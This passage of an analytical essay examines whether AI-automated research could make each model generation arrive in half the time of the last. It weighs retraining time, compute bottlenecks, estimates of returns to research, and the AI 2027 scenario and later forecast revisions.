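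| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, with a 100-day run, retraining makes the process take roughly three times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in the first calculation. The first calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over. In the simulation, research suddenly becomes ten times as fast while runs still take over three months. Research has sped up gradually so far, which supports the smaller estimate, provided that companies are shortening their runs.

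The dates in the table are less reliable than the ratios between them. In the simulation, the AI trains continuously and each improvement takes effect immediately, so it leaves out the minimum generation time that would keep capability finite.

### Improving a model without retraining it

A company can skip most of the training stage by improving a model it already has. As evidence of how far this can go, Kaplan's post compares AECI scores with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives the figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

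| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining of the four but scored below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Most of these gains must have come from training after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning.

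If this kind of training took one month instead of three in the 8-month example, the cycle would take 6 months with research at its original speed and would approach 2 months as research got faster. That would allow perhaps one more generation on the schedule. Changes to the program around the model can be even quicker.

The quick loops probably run out of improvements if the slow ones make no progress. Ord expects an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold to find some gains, but he thinks it very unlikely to take off without changes to the model itself. Reinforcement learning on an old pretrained network may also run out of gains, although the table shows that it can produce large ones first.

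A shortage of good training data could also become a bottleneck. Human experts now supply much of the best data, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that once AI is better than those experts, it will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce better data than humans do.

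### Whether fast researchers run out of chips

In the example so far, research is assumed to take half as long when the researchers become twice as fast. But researchers also need chips to run experiments.

Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a week, and 5 of them usually turn up something useful. If AI gives it a hundred times as many researchers, they will have far more ideas, but the laboratory can still test only 100 a week. The new researchers can help by choosing better experiments. If 20 of the 100 succeed, research goes four times as fast. Perfect choices would make it 20 times as fast, and after that only running more experiments would help. The researchers might also learn to get the same answers from experiments a tenth of the size, which would let the laboratory run 1,000 a week.

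Economists measure this trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which Kwa used for code and other work. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, the company uses about 2 per cent more compute per employee. If σ is 0, it keeps the ratio fixed at any price. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarce one limits output.

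The value matters a lot when AI multiplies the research workforce but the stock of chips stays fixed. This table uses the standard formula and assumes labour and compute matter equally at the start.

| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

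Kwa used Greenblatt's formula to turn staff speed into research speed, and that formula belongs to the row where σ is 1. If σ is 0.5 instead, the 4 months of research can never fall below 2, so a generation would always take at least 6 months with training and testing unchanged.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's estimated compute per employee with wages and the price of renting chips. One estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The other was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all.

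The two estimates use the same data but differ in what they count as a unit of experimentation. The first counts raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period. The companies responded by using far more compute per employee, as one would expect if compute and researchers were substitutes.

The second counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily use researchers instead.

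The disagreement is largely about whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. If researchers can learn what matters from small runs, a laboratory can do many experiments with the chips it has. If some problems appear only at full scale, it needs big experiments however clever its researchers are. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from smaller runs, because with a fixed ability to do so, experiments would still need more computing power as the models grow.

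Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their estimates. They had better data for the first, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right unit. They also had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

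A later Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, differs greatly. It attributes only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute to final training runs and the other 90 per cent to experiments, broadly defined. A wrong ratio wouldn't by itself bias the estimates of σ if it was equally wrong in every year. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be off, and the second could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could settle the question by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more easily, get an answer by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

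If the second estimate is right, a software-driven explosion looks unlikely. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, explosive growth requires new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, human researchers working at a steady pace would have been enough to set off an explosion without AI researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of getting around the limit. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more experiments. This works if the laboratory keeps the capability of its test models constant. If it uses the efficiency gains to make its models more capable, and its test models have to become more capable too, each experiment takes as much compute as before.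 The laboratory then faces the same choice as with training runs, between finishing sooner and building a more capable model.

### What Kaplan's statement implies

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic's training runs use. Sam McCandlish said on the same day that progress could continue to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

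This is good evidence that a better model doesn't need a much larger run, and therefore that training time needn't grow with each generation. It is weaker evidence about experiments, because Anthropic may have needed a great many of them to find the algorithms that kept its final runs small, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Better algorithms may also show their full value only in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining was worth a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If that gap reflects how algorithms work, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would eventually have methods it couldn't fully use. But the gap may only reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies building ever larger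 models had little reason to search for methods that work best on small ones.

AI agents that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the share was probably still low. If it keeps growing, the agents will increasingly compete with their own experiments for chips.

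METR found that no major bottleneck would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, which suggests that chips weren't yet a hard limit there. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. A shortage of compute can still slow research a good deal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies put no more than 15 per cent of their compute into research that makes AI more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

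Some models leave this issue out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, focuses on whether AI labour can replace human labour, and explicitly doesn't cover the conditions under which experiments or training runs could prevent an intelligence explosion.

### How long it takes to get more chips

A laboratory short of chips can try to get better ones or more of them. AI could help with both, but these feedback loops are much slower than the software loop. Forethought and Ord roughly estimate the delays.

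| Improvement | What causes the delay | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold | trying out the new version | from seconds |
| New model | training it | about 3 months, as of 2025 |
| Better chip design | adapting factories and making a stock of the new chips | many months |
| More chip factories | building them | years |
| A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology | developing it | decades |

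AI might shorten these delays too. But the whole halving schedule lasts 16 months, so a factory that takes years to build would open too late to help. Even a new chip design could miss most of the generations. Nearly all the useful chips would be ones that companies had planned before the schedule began.

Those existing plans do provide a lot of growth. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Suppose a laboratory's stock of chips grows at that rate, and it uses all the added chips to shorten training runs of a fixed size. In the 8-month example, the second run should start 6 months after the first, when the laboratory has about 1.8 times as many chips, which is nearly enough to halve the run. The third run should start 3 months after the second, when the stock has grown by only another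 35 per cent, and by the fourth run it grows by about 16 per cent more. Chips could therefore provide most of the first halving, but software would have to provide most of the later ones.

Supply could also grow more slowly. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

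### The wait before a model starts work

Testing takes up the last month of the example, and some of it can go faster. AI agents can run many tests in parallel and analyse the results more quickly than people do. Human review is harder to speed up, and the company has set a fixed length for some waits.

Anthropic adopted such a wait in November 2026. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, it won't use a new model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training ends. Safety and security research is exempt. Unlike a delayed public launch, this wait adds directly to the generation time, except where older models can carry on with the same work. The blog is sceptical of the rule because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

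The company also postponed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. So the delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks.

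Dario Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. A company could fit that wait into an 8-month cycle by doing other work in the meantime. If each cycle took half as long as the last, the third generation would have to arrive two months after the second, and even a 60-day wait would leave no time to build it.

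## Whether each generation improves research enough

Even if AI did all the research and the rest of the cycle sped up with it, the intervals between generations would not necessarily keep shrinking. Each new system works faster than the last, but its predecessors have already found the easiest improvements, so the next gain takes more work. The third premise of the halving schedule is that the extra speed outweighs the extra difficulty by enough to cut every interval in half.

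### How the next interval depends on the last

Economists have a standard equation for this, which comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the version that recent work applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The result depends mostly on the two exponents.

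- **λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort.** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many.
- **β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find.** If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, that percentage halves each time software efficiency quadruples.

Now let AI systems be the researchers. On a fixed stock of chips C, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them, so L = C × A. The equation becomes

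dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β). If a generation multiplies A by g, the growth rate rises by a factor of g^(λ−β). The next generation, if it also makes a g-fold gain, needs proportionally less time:

next interval = last interval × g^−(λ−β).

The formula is the same whether improvements feed back continuously or only when a new system takes over. If the first generation takes 8 months, the formula gives the following results.

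| λ − β | Next interval if each generation doubles A | Gain per generation needed to halve the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 5.7 months | 4-fold |
| 0.2 | 7 months | 32-fold |
| 0.1 | 7.5 months | 1,024-fold |
| 0 | 8 months | no gain is enough |
| −0.2 | 9.2 months | no gain is enough |

Doubling software efficiency halves the interval only in the first row. With λ no higher than 1, that row requires λ to be 1 and β to be 0, which means that no effort is duplicated and ideas never get harder to find. The series 2, 1, ½ depends on both assumptions. Forethought's central guess about retraining is that efficiency must double five times before progress goes twice as fast, which corresponds to the row for 0.2.

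The equation treats better software as a larger workforce, not a more intelligent one. Ord considers it something of a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that would help more. The equation can still account for a gain in intelligence as an equivalent number of extra researchers, but nobody has a good way to measure that number.

### The same returns, different schedules

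λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. If labour and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the two effects must balance, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Dividing one growth rate by the other then gives λ/β. This ratio is r, the returns to research: the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

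With compute fixed, progress accelerates if r is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β. How fast the intervals shrink depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone doesn't determine it. All four cases below have an r of 2.

| λ | β | λ − β | Gain needed to halve the interval | Ord's "r" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4-fold | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10-fold | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 32-fold | 1.2 |
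| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,024-fold | 1.1 |

The last column is included because sources define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, and others use it for λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition, so the two are easy to confuse, but an r of 1.2 means something quite different in each.

Lambert's point about similar agents trying the same solutions is a reason to expect a low λ. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents gets through many problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. He adds that he has less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing the work could change these results.

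Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. That was a single run on a program that people had already optimised heavily. A laboratory has many separate problems, so it could keep many agents busy before they began to repeat one another's work. It could also use more efficient software to make each agent think faster or for longer instead of running more copies.

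### What the past says about r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain r with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months if this pattern continued. So progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the work per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce. But even in the second case, each doubling takes only a quarter less time than the one before. Halving the time would take a 5.3-fold gain rather than a doubling.

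To estimate r for real software, Eth and Davidson relied mostly on work by Epoch AI, which compared efficiency growth in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. The last column below shows the result of the interval formula with λ set to 1.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Gain needed to halve the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | no gain is enough |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | about 2,000-fold |
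| Image recognition | 1.4 | 11-fold |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 6-fold |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 2.6-fold |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 2.5-fold |

Eth and Davidson's own estimate for algorithms in general shows how rough such figures can be. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first by the second gives 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

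They put more weight on image recognition because it is the closest to modern AI. The estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent both with intervals that lengthen and with intervals that halve after a 3.3-fold gain. The estimate also counts researchers without adjusting for changes in how good they were. It covers the compute needed to *train* a model, but the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to *run* one.

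Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought better post-training and other gains that multiply with better training algorithms might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities might double it again. That gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made all the past gains while their supply of chips was growing. More chips allow more experiments, and each new scale of computing may have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for. For a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2. Every doubling would take twice as long as the last if r were 0.5, whereas a fourfold gain would halve the interval if r were 2.

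A range with the threshold in the middle doesn't show whether progress would accelerate. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence. More recently, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to the essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Their finding makes an explosion less likely, but it means only that β is above 0. To rule out acceleration, β would have to be at least as large as λ.

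The value of r won't stay the same forever either. There must be some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and r falls to 0 as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be only just above human ability.

### How much one generation would have to gain

Eth and Davidson took software efficiency to be doubling about every six months in early 2025. At that pace, it improves 2.5-fold in an 8-month generation, less than the required 4-fold or 11-fold. Halving the next interval after a 2.5-fold gain would require an r of 4, the top of their range before they lowered it to account for fixed compute.

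The generations would instead take 8, 5, 3.2 and 2 months if r were 2, and 8, 6.1, 4.7 and 3.6 months if r were 1.4. In both cases, each generation would arrive substantially faster than the last, but not in half the time.

The calculation changes if automation brings a large jump in speed at the start. Eth and Davidson guessed that efficiency might double every month or two once AI could do the whole job. If that pace held for 8 months, a single generation would gain between 16-fold and 256-fold. An r of 1.33 would be enough to halve the next interval after a 16-fold gain, and 1.14 would be enough after a 256-fold gain. The premise therefore requires a very high r at the pace of 2025 but a much lower one at the pace they imagine, though r must still be above 1.

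### What better models add to research now

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the research labour. While people still do part of the work, the same doubling adds less labour. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (circulated by July 2026 and updated in September), Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how much less.

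Their basic model has two production functions, which are rules for turning inputs into an output. In the first, human researchers and AI systems build on existing algorithms to produce better ones. In the second, algorithms and training compute produce AI capability. Better algorithms therefore make AI more capable, which in turn helps researchers find further improvements to the algorithms.

They call the result a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress keeps getting faster even when the number of people and chips stays fixed. For this to happen, the loop must satisfy

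r × a × b > 1.

Here b is the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and a is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. In the fully automated model above, research effort rises by the same percentage as software efficiency, so a × b equals 1 and the condition is that r is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale chosen so that *a* is roughly the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point.

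- **r is about 1.** Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, and they assume that research effort did too.
- **b is about 6.5.** In practice, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.
- **a therefore has to be above about 0.15.** Each extra point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

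Nobody has measured *a* directly. As a rough check, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no proven benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which makes *r* × *a* × *b* about 0.56. If λ and β both equal 1 and the company stopped adding people and chips, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 35 per cent longer than the last.

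That verdict depends heavily on the inputs. The threefold yearly gain in software efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining alone. The paper also lists two later estimates for all of development, 3.5-fold and tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still tripled each year, r is 2.1 and the loop only just passes the threshold, with a strength of 1.2. With λ at 1, a generation would need to improve software about 3,000-fold to halve the next interval. A loop can therefore sustain itself and still fall far short of the halving schedule.

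Research effort may have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would lower r. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute that runs coding agents suggests this. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, r would be 0.7.

The fourfold gain is the least reliable number. It comes from the March staff survey, which almost certainly overstated the benefit, and it describes work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. It also covers only people's work, but research needs compute too. The table shows the strength of the loop under three estimates of the gain over those 16 points, using Greenblatt's rough formula to account for fixed compute.

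| Rise in research productivity | Loop strength if r is 1 | If r is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold: the staff survey at face value | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.15-fold: the survey, allowing for fixed compute | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.27-fold: Redwood Research's guess for staff, with the same allowance | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about twelve. In a July 2026 note for METR about an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration very loose and meant as a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they could not rule out a sustained, rapid acceleration.

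### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

Naam gives the most quoted version of the sceptical case. He writes that the best data available in September 2026 imply the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that each further gain requires much more money, compute and research than the last, so keeping up the present pace may itself require better AI.

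Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own estimate is much less pessimistic. They estimate a strength of 0.56, which means the loop needs to be about 1.8 times stronger, rather than five to ten times. With r at 1, their model gives Naam's range only if AI made research just 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points. That assumption is defensible, since it is close to Redwood's guess for the spring of 2026. But it is at the low end of a very wide range, and with r at 2.1 the same productivity gain would leave the loop only about two to five times too weak.

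Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. One of his supporting arguments, that progress showed no sign of speeding up, became harder to defend within weeks, when METR found in October that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up that began in late 2025, and guessing that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

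This is evidence that AI now adds a lot to research. It doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was adding people and chips the whole time. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who pointed out that the company's compute spending seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Robin Hanson, who raised the question of rising difficulty on the Extropians list in 1996, offers other possible explanations in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*: a one-time jump, benchmarks that no longer measure much, or a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning.

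The more direct test is whether a, the gain in research per point of capability, is rising. Cunningham and colleagues think it probably is, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Taken at face value, Anthropic's autumn figures fit that view. Staff put their gain at about 6-fold with Mythos 5 and 12-fold with the best internal model. If that model was Model 4, it scored about 6 points higher on AECI than Mythos 5.1, and presumably at least as far above Mythos 5. The rise from 6-fold to 12-fold is then at most 12 per cent per point. Over the 39 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Model 4, a 12-fold gain averages less than 7 per cent per point. So the later steps seem to help more, but even these generous figures are below the 15 per cent threshold. AECI points may also not be exactly equivalent to ECI points.

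### What full automation would change

All these measurements come from a period when people did much of the work. Naam argues that even full automation would leave the loop too weak, but automation would change one of the numbers he relies on.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating a without a staff survey, by multiplying the value of one ECI point, measured in extra AI researchers, by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Based on older data on the trade-off between training and running models, one more point is worth running roughly 16 to 35 per cent more copies. If r were 1, the strength of the loop would be between about 0.5 and 1 if half of all research spending went on AI researchers, and between about 1 and 2 if all of it did.

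The feedback loop could become several times stronger if AI did more of the research, even if each point of capability still improved an AI researcher by the same amount. AI's share can't reach 100 per cent while research also needs chips for experiments, and it may stay well below that if labour and compute substitute for each other as poorly as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests. No laboratory has published this share, which Cunningham and colleagues think is still low.

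Money could also strengthen the loop, because better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data for making still better models. The full version of the paper's model includes both effects, so AI progress could sustain itself even if the research loop alone fell short. The paper's estimate leaves out the revenue effect, partly because it works more slowly. That is probably reasonable for a schedule that lasts 16 months.

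*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects a much larger change. AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems in mathematics in about three years. He thinks AI research is like mathematics in that researchers can check the results and models can practise thousands of times. He calculates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and without nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much work each week.

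The fiftyfold gain would come only once, so his comparison with mathematics matters more for the third premise. If each round of training makes a model much better at research, as it did at mathematics, *a* would be far higher than any survey has suggested. The comparison is weaker for results that take a large training run to check, because a model can't practise on thousands of those.

### Better at research, or only at parts of it

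An AI model can become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by modeling two kinds of capability. *Narrow* capability helps to find better algorithms, and *broad* capability matters to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research. The intervals between generations could therefore shrink while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grew no faster than before.

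How likely that is depends on whether skills carry over from one kind of work to another. Hanson leans towards the view that general intelligence consists of a great many separate skills rather than a few powerful ways of learning. If he is right, gains in mathematics and coding would spread slowly to other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but note that a narrow system might discover something that helps everywhere, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

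The same problem can arise within AI research. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others, particularly those where a test takes little compute, such as making a model run faster. Testing a new network design takes much more. Cunningham and colleagues show that this uneven improvement can produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls.

Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI doubles the efficiency of that process, the whole run becomes 33 per cent more efficient. The second doubling adds 20 per cent and the third 11 per cent. However many more follow, the run never becomes more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. Some individual processes have similar limits. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, nobody can make it more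 than twice as fast on that chip.

In the interval formula, g is the gain in overall efficiency, so in this example it falls towards 1. The intervals then stop getting shorter, even if λ is well above β. For them to keep getting shorter, AI would also have to improve the other half of the run.

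## What forecasting models predict for successive generations

Few forecasts of AI-driven research give the length of a generation. Most predict when AI will reach some level of ability, or how much progress will fit into a year. We can still estimate the intervals between generations that each forecast implies.

### The five agents of *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast that describes separate AI generations is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story in which five successive systems gradually take over research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario.

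The scenario measures the speed of research with a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, but it covers only algorithmic progress. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more compute.

| System | In use from | Gap since the last system | Research multiplier |
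|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | – | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 13 to 15 months | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 2 months | 4, then 10 in June and 25 in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 6 months | 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 2 months | – |

In the scenario, the gaps between successive generations from Agent-1 to Agent-5 are about 14, 2, 6 and 2 months, so they do not halve each time. But they total about 24 months, close to the 26 that a halving schedule of 14, 7, 3.5 and 1.75 months would give. Someone who knew only the first and last dates could easily conclude that the gaps had been halving.

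The gap before Agent-4 is longer than the gap before Agent-3, even though research is much faster by then, because Agent-4 is a much bigger step. Agent-3 is about six months of ordinary algorithmic progress ahead of Agent-2, achieved in two months at a multiplier of 3. Agent-4 is roughly seven years of ordinary progress ahead of Agent-3, achieved in six months as the multiplier climbs from 4 to 50.

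The names are also a poor guide to generation time. From Agent-2 onwards, OpenBrain updates its model every day, and Agent-4 starts out as a copy of Agent-3. By June 2027 the company no longer starts giant training runs and relies on nearly continuous reinforcement learning. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the race ending, Agent-5 keeps rewiring itself, but no system replaces it until 2029, when America and China agree on a joint successor. That gap is longer than a year, so even in this very fast scenario the intervals between named systems don't shrink towards zero.

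The gaps between the scenario's milestones come closer to the pattern 8, 4, 2. OpenBrain has an AI that matches the best human coders in March 2027, one that matches the best researchers in August, one far better than any researcher in November, and superintelligence in December. The gaps are five months, three months and one month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long people alone would need for each step, then shortened the estimate to allow for help from AI. But they also chose the levels of ability, and different levels would have given different gaps. Because the gaps are times between levels of ability, they are more like doubling times than generation times.

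The authors also do not expect the acceleration to last. In one of their examples, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year until AI suddenly makes research a hundred times as fast. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it stops falling.

### How the forecast has moved

*AI 2027*'s authors never thought the intelligence explosion was more likely than not to happen by 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario as a story, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the others' medians were later. He suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. The authors kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year.

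Their forecasts have since moved by years in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI matches the best coders | March 2027 in the scenario; Lifland's median 2030 |
| December 2025 | full automation of coding | May 2031 in the new model |
| Early 2026 | full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI matches the best researchers | probably in 2027, according to all the forecasters |

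In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. The new model's representative date for superintelligence was July 2034, according to 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Kokotajlo said in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

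Three months later, AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By mid-2026 the group judged that the world was moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects in the middle of the year, but as far as the forecasters could tell, this had not happened.

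The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median for an AI that can do all AI research as well as the best people moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4 per cent.

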